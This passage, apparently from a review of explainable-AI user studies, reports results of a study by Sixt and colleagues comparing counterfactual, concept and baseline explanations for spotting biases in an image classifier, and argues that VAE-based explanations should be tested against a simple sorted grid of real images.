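|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 | 85.9% | 100% |
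| Colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | 3.5–3.6% | 0.00 | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Overall, participants were right 84.5 per cent of the time with counterfactuals and 80.8 per cent with the baseline, a difference that was not statistically significant. With concepts they scored 32.2 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The counterfactuals did help people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in the grid. They were worse for the background because they changed it slightly, by an average of 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 participants who mentioned this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

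Sixt and colleagues count that answer as wrong because changing the background didn't move the score in a consistent direction. But changing the background altered the decision about two-thirds as often as changing the block shape, which they count as relevant. Whether the participants were wrong therefore depends partly on what "relevant" means, as Shanklin and colleagues would expect.

The result is a warning for VAE traversals, which also often change irrelevant properties along with the intended one. In addition, their decoders lose detail that an invertible network keeps. LAPEX outperformed a static map of real images on some questions, but its small study did not include a grid of images sorted by the classifier's score. Such a grid takes almost no effort to make and contains only real images, so a VAE explanation should have to outperform it.
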